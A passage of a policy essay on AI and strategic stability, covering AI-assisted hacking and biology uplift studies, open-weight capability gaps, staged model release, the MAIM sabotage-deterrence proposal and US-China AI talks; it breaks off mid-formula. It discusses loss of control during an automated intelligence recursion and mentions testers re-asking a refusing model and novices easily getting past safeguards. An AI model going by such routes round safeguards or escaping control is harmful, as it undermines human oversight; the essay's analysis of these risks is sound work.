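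Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that the defender patches every flaw both sides find, so their model matches the column with full patching. They also assumed that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, which understates the defender's chances. If everyone used the same AI model and it found the same 50 flaws, a defender who patched those 50 quickly would leave the attacker no flaws to exploit. Their third assumption, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, understates the attacker's chances, because programmers keep writing new code and defenders have to find its flaws faster than programmers create them.

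They concluded that the short-term effect of automatic flaw-finding was unclear, but that in the long run it would decisively favour defence if defenders could find the large majority of their flaws and stay ahead of new ones. When they wrote this seven years ago, human experts still found flaws that automatic tools missed. AI can now find a much larger share of flaws, but nobody can measure that share for a real system, because that would require knowing how many flaws remain undiscovered.

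Other conflicts may never reach the safer stage. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. If ten missiles attack, two get through on average. If 1,000 attack and the ship has enough interceptors for all of them, the average rises to 200. A wall of interceptors dense enough to stop every missile would protect the ship, but the interceptors would start to get in each other's way. A swarm of defensive drones might form such a wall, because drones can hover and coordinate, though Garfinkel and Dafoe were far from certain.

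These cases differ in whether defenders can cover every route of attack and whether their defenses actually block those routes. Regularly updated software has a reasonable chance of meeting both conditions, but a water system that nobody can switch off for repairs meets only the first at best.

### How long is the head start?

A developer can let defenders use a model first instead of releasing it to everyone at once. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026.

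The value of such a head start depends on how soon others can download an equally capable model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI based this on two kinds of test. On 70 short problems, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A long run through the simulation cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which did not get as far.

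These tests exaggerate what a model could do against a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and nothing happened to a model that set off an alarm. But they may understate the abilities of open-weight models, since AISI made no special effort to get their best performance. Safeguards hardly interfered, because DeepSeek's model refused only occasionally, and when it did, the testers asked again.

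In April, two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Such close timing makes it harder for one careful company to hold back a capability, because its competitors may be only weeks behind.

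If open-weight models took the same four to seven months to match Mythos Preview, they would do so between August and November 2026. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported a similar warning from Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI. But AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jumps.

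British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at attacking software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Defenders may have longer to prepare this time before open-weight models catch up, but they would be unwise to count on that, since the gap has been shrinking and one good release could close much of it.

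What defenders can do with four to seven months depends on how quickly they repair flaws. Suppose a new model lets them find 90 of a system's 100 flaws immediately, and attackers will find 90% of the flaws still unrepaired when an equally good model becomes public. The table shows how many flaws attackers would find on that day.

| Defenders' head start | Usable flaws if defenders patch 15 a month | If they patch 5 a month |
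|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| 4 months | 36 | 72 |
| 7 months | 9 | 58.5 |

For a company that repairs its software quickly, three extra months cut the number from 36 to 9. They barely help a slow company, and the money might be better spent hiring people to install patches. A head start also does little for a town's water company if only large technology firms get the model and nobody updates the town's equipment. It can even do some harm, because attackers can use a published patch to find the old flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

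The drawback of staged access is that it lets a company choose who is protected first. This seems acceptable for a few months, if the company publishes a list of who has access, because the alternative is to give the model to every criminal on the same day. A permanent restriction is harder to justify, particularly if the company's own government is one of the few with access and is using the model to attack other people's systems.

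### Can novices use AI to do dangerous biology?

Nobody can update human bodies overnight, the way a software patch can update millions of computers. Vaccine makers worked unusually fast against Covid-19, but the first authorisations still took most of a year, and vaccinating most people took longer. That is well beyond a head start of four to seven months. Defenders also can't prepare a specific vaccine for a disease that doesn't exist yet. The column in which defenders patch half of what they find probably overstates how well they would do in biology, so much depends on whether AI helps people make dangerous organisms.

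LeCun relied on a RAND study that, as he described it to TIME, found that the models of early 2024 gave would-be attackers no help with biological weapons. He called future systems "a different story". According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, newer models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting lab work.

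*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do the work in a real laboratory, rather than just answer questions about it. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that together resembled making a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards turned off.

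Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, but this difference could have been due to chance. The AI group also tended to get further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn to handle equipment more easily by watching someone do it.

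AI may still have made a difference. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. If 20 in 100 novices would manage a task without AI, about 28 would manage it with AI, with a plausible range of 15 to 52.

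The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn an average student into a competent virologist in two months. It is much weaker evidence about the worst case, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. A terrorist group may have more time or a trained member, and it needs only one success. But the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set anything up, tasks that would have stopped many real groups. The models tested are now more than a year out of date.

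*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a far larger effect when novices worked only on computers. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with just the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no AI. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses despite the safeguards. This is a reason not to be complacent about closed models, because a safeguard that novices can easily get around gives the company only a little more control than an open release would.

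Together, the two studies suggest that hands-on skill was still the main obstacle in 2025. That may change if future models explain practical work better and machines do more of it. Neither study measured how much the same models help people who track outbreaks or develop vaccines, so they don't show whether AI favours attack or defence in biology. But defenders can act on that help only slowly, so it has to be very large to make up for the delay.

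### Spreading protection without spreading the weapon

People don't have to own a powerful AI model to be protected by one. If a software company uses a model to find and repair flaws in a browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who have never used AI. The same is true of vaccines and of better ventilation, which slows the spread of many diseases, including unknown ones. LeCun's comparison with the police fits this arrangement better than open release, since police protect people who own no weapons.

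This is close to what Buterin proposes, and he does not oppose all controls. Coinlive reports that in a January 2025 follow-up he suggested making users, deployers and developers legally responsible for harm, and building a worldwide "soft pause" into computer hardware. That puts him closer to Hendrycks and colleagues than the word "acceleration" suggests, since both would spread technology that helps defenders more than attackers. They differ more over concentrated power, because a government could abuse a switch that can pause the world's computers.

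The difficulty for both is that a general-purpose model's useful and dangerous abilities are released together. The same model may help a doctor read scans, a newspaper search through leaked accounts and a criminal break into a hospital. Wide release does the most good for ordinary skills like reading, writing and translation, where a single bad user can do only limited harm. It is also reasonable for finding flaws in regularly updated software, once defenders have had a head start. It is hardest to justify for abilities like designing dangerous organisms or attacking equipment that takes years to repair, because one person could cause enormous harm and the well-meaning majority could do little to stop it in time.

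A company that runs its own model can treat these requests differently, although imperfectly. It can't do so after an open release, since users can often undo a model's training to refuse, and nobody can recall the copies. Developers could instead leave the most dangerous biological material out of the training data, so that users who undo the refusals would get less dangerous information. This is harder to do for hacking, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software is usually also good at finding flaws in software.

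## Can states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage?

In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutually assured destruction (MAD). Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect them to disable its project before it succeeded.

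### Why a rival's success and its failure are both threats

Suppose Chinese leaders learn that an American project is close to superintelligence. If the project succeeds and the American government controls the system, the government could speed up every kind of weapons research. It might learn to find China's submarines and mobile missiles, or to stop any missiles that survived a first strike, and China could rely only on America's promise not to use these abilities. If the builders instead lose control of the system, China is in as much danger as everyone else. Chinese leaders therefore have a reason to stop the project without waiting to see which of these happens. American leaders would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

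Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take one year. They think a recursion at full speed would probably end in a loss of control, because today's safeguards are only partly reliable and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages.

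*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects two other ways of dealing with the danger. In the first, governments would agree to pause once tests show that a model has hazardous abilities. But armies want many of those abilities, and without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. In the second, one country would try to win outright, for example through the "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has suggested. But satellites could easily spot such a facility, many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and China would be unlikely to wait for it to succeed.

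### A ladder of sabotage

An *escalation ladder* is a series of steps, each more severe than the last, that a state can climb while its rival still has a chance to back down. The one that Hendrycks and colleagues describe runs roughly as follows:

- espionage against the developers,
- covert sabotage that slows the project, or theft of the model,
- open cyberattacks on datacentres or their power plants,
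- physical strikes on the same targets, and
- wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

They expect physical strikes to be unnecessary. They also think states are already in this position, with or without a signed agreement, because large datacentres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get at it, and a rival could sabotage it during the years of construction.

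"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a standoff based on threats of sabotage probably won't stay peaceful unless states take steps to stabilize it. It recommends that each government tell the others which projects it would not tolerate and how far it would go to stop them, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It also says states should build large datacentres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from a datacentre that just runs chatbots. An AI system might do some of the inspecting, since it could read a company's code on site and report only whether the project was following the rules.

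The last and strangest measure is to leave datacentres unfortified. If MAIM works, it does so by keeping AI projects vulnerable, much as the ABM Treaty kept cities vulnerable. A state that could protect its project from sabotage would be free to race, and even a rumour that it was seeking such protection might frighten its rivals into acting early.

This is in tension with another part of the same strategy, which asks developers to guard their models against theft by terrorists. Good security keeps out spies as well as terrorists. Some level of security may stop a criminal gang but not the Chinese or American intelligence services, but that level will get harder to find as AI makes gangs better at hacking.

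### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name suggests a closer resemblance to nuclear deterrence than there is.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What does each side threaten?** | The other side's cities | The other side's AI project, and possibly more if that fails |
| **When would it carry out the threat?** | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **Can it see the act it wants to deter?** | Usually, since satellites and radar can detect missiles, though they have given false alarms | Often not, since much of the progress is in software |
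| **Does anyone need to know who attacked?** | Yes, or the victim can't retaliate against the right country | Not to stop the project, but the victim may blame the wrong country |
| **What would the target lose?** | Much of its population | Months or years of work, and perhaps its datacentres |
| **What happens if deterrence fails once?** | Possibly the end of both countries | Sabotage may still stop the project. If it doesn't, one state may dominate the rest or lose control of its AI |

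MAIM has one real advantage over MAD because it works by prevention rather than retaliation. Once a nuclear war has begun, carrying out the threat saves nobody, so nuclear deterrence has to work every time. Sabotage can still succeed after the threat has failed, and a state that ignored the warning might lose its project without any city being destroyed. Sabotage is therefore mostly deterrence by denial, but it becomes deterrence by punishment near the top of the escalation ladder, where states threaten targets unrelated to AI.

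In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, such as a clear trigger, a visible attack and weapons that are very hard to lose control of. They judged that MAIM lacks four of these and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that critics were judging MAIM by the standards of a different system. A state can disrupt a project without having been attacked, they wrote, so MAIM doesn't require retaliation or attribution.

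That is right about a single act of sabotage, but less convincing about a lasting standoff. Large training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and his co-authors count this as useful cover for saboteurs, but it also means that an innocent failure can look like an attack. They also want early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, which works only if the rival realises that someone sabotaged its project and knows who did it.

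The ability to retaliate also matters. If the United States wrecked China's project and China could not do the same in return, the United States would be alone in the race. That prospect would give each government a reason to sabotage the other first and carry on building. To prevent this, both would need a kind of second-strike capability, the ability to sabotage a rival even after being sabotaged themselves.

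### Where is the line, and is there time to act?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the *red line*, the act that triggers the threatened response. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The threatening state must also have the means and the will to act. The threat must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival's leaders must care about costs and benefits.

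He thinks MAIM fails first because of its red line. Hendrycks has proposed drawing it at a recursion in which thousands of AIs do fully automated research. But a laboratory can approach that point gradually. Suppose AI does 40% of its research in January, 43% in February and 46% in March. At that rate, the laboratory will pass 90% in the summer of the following year without doing anything very different from one month to the next. A model that a company builds to write ordinary software will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can also keep improving a model after they have trained it, in ways they don't foresee.

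Abecassis also argues that the plan for inspections is circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it is supposed to use the threat to get the inspections. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets it can already see, such as ordinary datacentres or assets unrelated to AI, but that looks a lot like blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments could start with a vague line and make it clearer through regular talks.

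Vague lines can deter, but the power grid is a favourable example because everyone would notice a national blackout, even if nobody had agreed beforehand how long it had to last to cross the line. A foreign intelligence service might not notice when a laboratory fully automated its research, and the laboratory's own managers might disagree about the date.

The two sides also disagree about how long a recursion would take. Abecassis cites people who find it plausible that one could finish too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time. Suppose a rival needs two months to detect a recursion, one to decide and one to act. It could then sabotage a year-long recursion with eight months to spare, but a six-week recursion would finish before the rival had detected it. At the tenfold speed in the original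 proposal, four months of recursion would produce more than three years of progress at the old pace. Even if the recursion takes a year, the saboteur might therefore face a much more capable opponent than the one it first detected, possibly with much better cyber defences.

The safer response to this uncertainty is to draw the line earlier. MIRI suggests drawing it at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres, both of which are much easier to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may prove necessary. But a line that early would also delay much useful AI, so governments would be less willing to agree to it.

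### What can one side see of the other's project?

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and photograph datacentres, but that these don't reliably show how far a project has got. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it surprised senior officials in Washington and many leading American developers, because clever design had let the company use much less computing power than they expected. The work is also hard to monitor because it is spread over many places. When Arnold wrote, at least a dozen American laboratories were developing advanced models, some of them at several sites.

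A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and attack a superintelligence project that doesn't exist, or it might miss a real breakthrough. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 5% chance a rival is secretly running a recursion, in which AI autonomously develops better AI. Suppose also that spies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't. About 68% of alarms would then be false.

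| | Rival is running a recursion | Rival is not | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases out of 1,000** | 50 | 950 | |
| **Alarms with spies alone** | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| **Alarms if inspections cut false alarms to 1%** | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |

With spies alone, about two alarms in three are false, even though the spies are fairly good. A government that believed superintelligence would let its rival dominate it forever might act on an alarm anyway. Arnold describes how this could escalate, as each side reasons that the other will attack its datacentres if it suspects a breakthrough, and so decides to attack first. Schelling described the same problem with missiles and called it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

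The danger of mistaken sabotage also grows with the number of states watching a project. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival finds its project unacceptable. If five rivals each had an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly reaching that conclusion, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 23%.

A spy who can see how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal the methods that got it there, so the laboratory's government may treat monitoring as theft. Each side also has a reason to spread false information that makes its project look less advanced. Arnold thinks monitoring is easier for China for now, because security at Western laboratories is lax and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate.

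Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. Governments that can't see what a rival is doing will be tempted to act early. MAIM at least comes with proposals for inspections and clearer communication.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks relations between states would be calm without MAIM. But the inspections and talks are the parts of the proposal that would reduce tension, and states could have those without announcing that they are ready to sabotage each other. The announcement might even make inspections harder to get, because an inspector who can confirm that a datacentre is harmless can also help to choose targets. Hendrycks and Khoja think states won't open their laboratories without strong pressure. That may be true, and it is a better argument for the threat than the claim that MAIM merely describes what states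 would do anyway.

### Would sabotage work, and would anyone dare?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a determined state, which could rebuild its datacentres, move the work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. MIRI estimates that it damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. If an AI developer lost 11% of its chips and carried on with the rest, a training run planned for 90 days would take 101 days.

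Abecassis also describes war games in which players representing the United States and China secretly sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither, and he had not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development in a game. War games are weak evidence about what sabotage can do, since someone has to decide beforehand how well it works. But they do show that both sides might tolerate constant low-level sabotage and keep racing, a possibility that the name "Assured Malfunction" obscures.

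States may also be unwilling to carry out sabotage. Governments currently regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a datacentre as an outrage. The American nuclear policy review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering even a cyberattack on an American project would have to weigh possible nuclear war now against possible domination later. Wildeford and Delaney think those leaders might well choose to risk domination.

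They also question whether the result would be domination. The United States was only about six months ahead of China when they wrote. If progress stays gradual, China might keep up or steal the leading model, and its nuclear forces might still be able to retaliate. Sabotage would then be a very risky way to prevent an outcome China could tolerate. Chinese leaders might even prefer theft, since it would close the gap without destroying anything, but two governments would then be trying to control the same dangerous system.

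Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They think intelligence agencies will understand this, and that their job already includes spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology. Security at most laboratories is poor, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Governments' views of what counts as an outrage can also change, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

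A major power could probably disrupt a rival's project badly today, and the vulnerability of supply chains matters more than anything a single cyberattack could do. But a state that threatens sabotage has to convince its rival that it can stop the project, repeatedly if necessary, without starting a war. It can't easily prove this, because demonstrating a cyberattack lets the victim repair the weakness, whereas a nuclear power could test one bomb and still have the others.

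### What is left to lose?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for RAND, examin​es the proposal. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, it argues that a threat of sabotage might not deter a rival even if the rival believed it. The rival would lose its project whether it gave in to the threat or ignored it, so it might as well try.

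The arithmetic bears them out. Suppose a state values getting superintelligence first at 100, and stopping, if its rival stops as well, at 50. If sabotage also leaves it with 50, then trying is worth more than stopping even when sabotage works 99% of the time, since 99% of 50 plus 1% of 100 is 50.5. To deter the state, sabotage has to leave it worse off than stopping would. If *q* is the chance that sabotage works, the difference has to be at least

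50 × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

| Chance that sabotage works | How much worse off than stopping it must leave the builder |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 5.6 |
| 75% | 16.7 |
| 50% | 50 |

If sabotage is nearly certain to work, a small extra loss is enough to deter the builder, and wasting a few hundred billion dollars on a ruined project would probably suffice. If sabotage works only half the time, it has to leave the builder with nothing, which would take far more than a broken datacentre. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without using numbers. Where sabotage can only delay a project, the threat has to include wider punishment, which brings back the danger of escalation that MAIM was supposed to limit.

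Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a state races anyway. The threat could push it towards slower and less risky methods than a recursion. Defending against sabotage would use up money it might have spent on research. If it fortified its datacentres and refused to negotiate, it would reveal its intentions, and its rivals could consider what they call "sober next steps".

The first two points are reasonable, although a state that expected sabotage might also hurry. The last is less reassuring, because a level-headed state's next step against a fortified datacentre would presumably be to bomb it. A state might also fortify its datacentres because others had threatened them, which would be another instance of the security dilemma.

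Another possible remedy, based on the table, is to make stopping more attractive. If sabotage works 75% of the time and leaves the builder with 40, trying to build is worth 55. That is better than stopping if stopping is worth 50, but worse if it is worth 60. Abecassis mentions sharing the benefits of AI as one way to raise the value of restraint. Promises matter here as much as threats, because stopping was valued at 50 on the assumption that the rival would stop too. A state that expects its rival to carry on gains very little by stopping.

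Rehman and his co-authors also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is coercing its rivals, who are defending themselves. This would be persuasive if everyone agreed which projects were bids for dominance, but the American government would presumably describe its own project as research, or as a defence against China's.

### Preventive attack and the example of Iran

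Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage "preemption", but strategists usually reserve that word for striking an enemy who is about to attack. Most of the sabotage in MAIM would be *preventive*, meaning that it would target a rival's growing capability before it becomes a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

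Neither attack took place. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the United States accepted it. This counts against the claim that no great power would tolerate a rival's bid for a decisive weapon, since America was then far stronger than China and expected the test. American leaders evidently thought a nuclear-armed China was bad but bearable. Supporters of MAIM would say that superintelligence is different because no state could tolerate a rival that had it. They may be right, but leaders would have to believe this before a rival built superintelligence, and strongly enough to risk a war.

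Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which has faced almost every step on their ladder. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, and assassins killed several Iranian scientists. Iran replaced the centrifuges and enriched more uranium than before, some of it at Fordow, a plant it had built inside a mountain. In 2015, it accepted strict limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. When the United States left the agreement in 2018, international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

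Iran then gradually abandoned them. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites in June 2025, after which Iran cut back its cooperation with inspectors. By the spring of 2026, the United States and Iran were at war. President Trump was still telling Xi Jinping in November that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

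Iran's case offers mixed evidence on whether preventive sabotage works. Iran still has no bomb, more than twenty years after the world learned of its secret enrichment plant, and sabotage may have contributed to that. But sabotage did not persuade Iran to stop, and after repeated attacks it built deeper bunkers, enriched uranium to higher levels and allowed fewer inspections. Iran showed the clearest restraint under an agreement that let inspectors in, though Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly answer that it might never have signed without years of pressure.

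A great power's AI project would in most respects be harder to stop than Iran's nuclear programme. China could destroy many American cities, which Iran could not seriously threaten. Uranium also has to be enriched in large plants that do little else, while a datacentre can process hospital records one week and run AI systems that develop better AI the next. However, datacentres are harder to hide in mountains than centrifuges are.

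Sabotage that delays an AI project by two years might decide the outcome of the competition, whereas Iran's nuclear programme has lasted for decades. But if the saboteur kept working on its own AI project during those two years, the victim would have good reason to see the sabotage as a bid for dominance.

States outside the race also pose a danger. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads and little AI of its own to lose. A balance of sabotage between the United States and China would reassure Russia only if it was sure the balance would hold.

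### Surviving a rival's breakthrough

A state would have less reason to attack a rival's project if it expected to survive the project's success. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop this idea for RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) They argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries develop. Their goal is to avoid disaster however the race turns out and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

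The idea comes from the Cold War, when the superpowers became less nervous as their forces became more likely to survive an attack. The comparison fits well, because a country whose power grid, hospitals and nuclear command could withstand a sudden jump in a rival's abilities would be under less pressure to strike first. A false alarm about a recursion would then be less likely to start a war.

Rideout and MAIM conflict over how vulnerable AI projects should be. Supporters of MAIM want the projects to stay exposed, while Frelinger and Mueller want an AI industry that can withstand an attack. A rival might see stronger datacentres as preparation for an unstoppable race. Better protection for hospitals and power stations would worry it less, because this helps a country survive a rival's breakthrough without making the country's own project harder to stop. A government that wanted some of the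 benefits of both strategies could start by protecting these services.

How much resilience can achieve depends on how powerful superintelligence turns out to be. If it gives its owner a large but limited advantage, and rivals have a year or two to respond, riding it out is much safer than attacking datacentres. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right that its owner could overwhelm every other state, good preparation might only delay defeat. Riding it out also does little to reduce the risk of losing control of a superintelligence, because it doesn't slow AI progress.

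In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr takes a middle position. He proposes combining resilience, mutual restraint and assurances to the other side as an alternative to threats of preventive war. States would need a way to verify that restraint, and critics and supporters of MAIM have similar views on this. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to move from espionage and sabotage towards limits verified by inspections and by chips that can confirm their location. Abecassis wants limits that are easy to monitor. The two sides disagree mainly about whether states will accept verification before they fear sabotage.

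Verification has a practical advantage over the threat of sabotage because it can still help when it is imperfect. Inspections that catch four out of five secret projects make cheating less attractive and let honest governments show that they are honest. If sabotage works at the same rate, the rival still has a one in five chance of building superintelligence, and the attack will have given it strong reason to be hostile.

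### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have made some progress in talks since September 2026, though not on anything as ambitious as this. After a summit in Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They could not agree on what to call the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government on the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't mean that the talks are about superintelligence in MAIM's sense.

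Experts interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

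Even a modest communication channel could help with one of MAIM's worst problems, the difficulty of telling an accident from an attack. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese military network, or a Chinese training run failed for no obvious reason, officials could ask each other what had happened before anyone retaliated. The other side might lie, and a government that had sent the agent deliberately would call it an accident. But a record of honest reports about small incidents would make a denial in a large one easier to believe.

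Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, had said beforehand that the dialogue would include sharing good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. China's official news agency gave a less specific account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

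Trump went further on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. The day before, he had opposed global AI rules at the summit of Pacific leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since he may prefer a deal between two powers to rules for everyone, but they don't suggest that a detailed agreement is close.

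None of the commitments announced so far limits how capable a system either country may build, sets a threshold that would justify sabotage, or lets inspectors into a datacentre. The rule about military operations concerns how armies use AI, and a government could follow it while having AI systems autonomously develop more capable ones.

Competition has continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in datacentres abroad. This is a mild, legal way to slow a rival's project, and so far the only one that the United States openly uses. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also says that American laboratories must keep their lead, as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Under MAIM, however,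 a large enough American lead would provoke an attack.

Trump has said that he will penalise American companies that build datacentres abroad. That would keep more of the likely targets on American soil, where a strike would be much more likely to start a war. China might then be more reluctant to attack, but a mistake would also be more dangerous.

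## Does the fear of a shared catastrophe restrain an AI race?

Losing control of a superintelligence could hurt the country that built it as much as any other, so the danger could restrain a race without anyone being willing to carry out a threat, as MAIM requires. In December 2025, David Tan, a finance scholar at Macquarie University in Sydney, released a model in which two governments that understand this danger don't slow down, though it seems natural to expect that they would, and that they would slow down more the worse the disaster might be. The revised version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI.

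### How the catastrophe cancels out

In Tan's model, two states can each deploy AGI. Whichever does so first is the leader, and the other is the follower. What they can expect depends on five quantities:

- *V*, the value of the prize if the AGI is safe;
- *I*, what it costs the leader to deploy;
- *p*, the probability that the AGI is safe;
- *S*, the follower's share of the prize; and
- *D*, the harm that each state suffers if the AGI is not safe.

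The leader can expect (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*, and the follower can expect *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*. A state prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is higher. The expected harm, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both, so it cancels out of the comparison. As long as the follower's share is below half, leading is better when

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*).

The result is different if a state compares deploying with nobody deploying, which is worth 0. Deployment is then worth its risk only if

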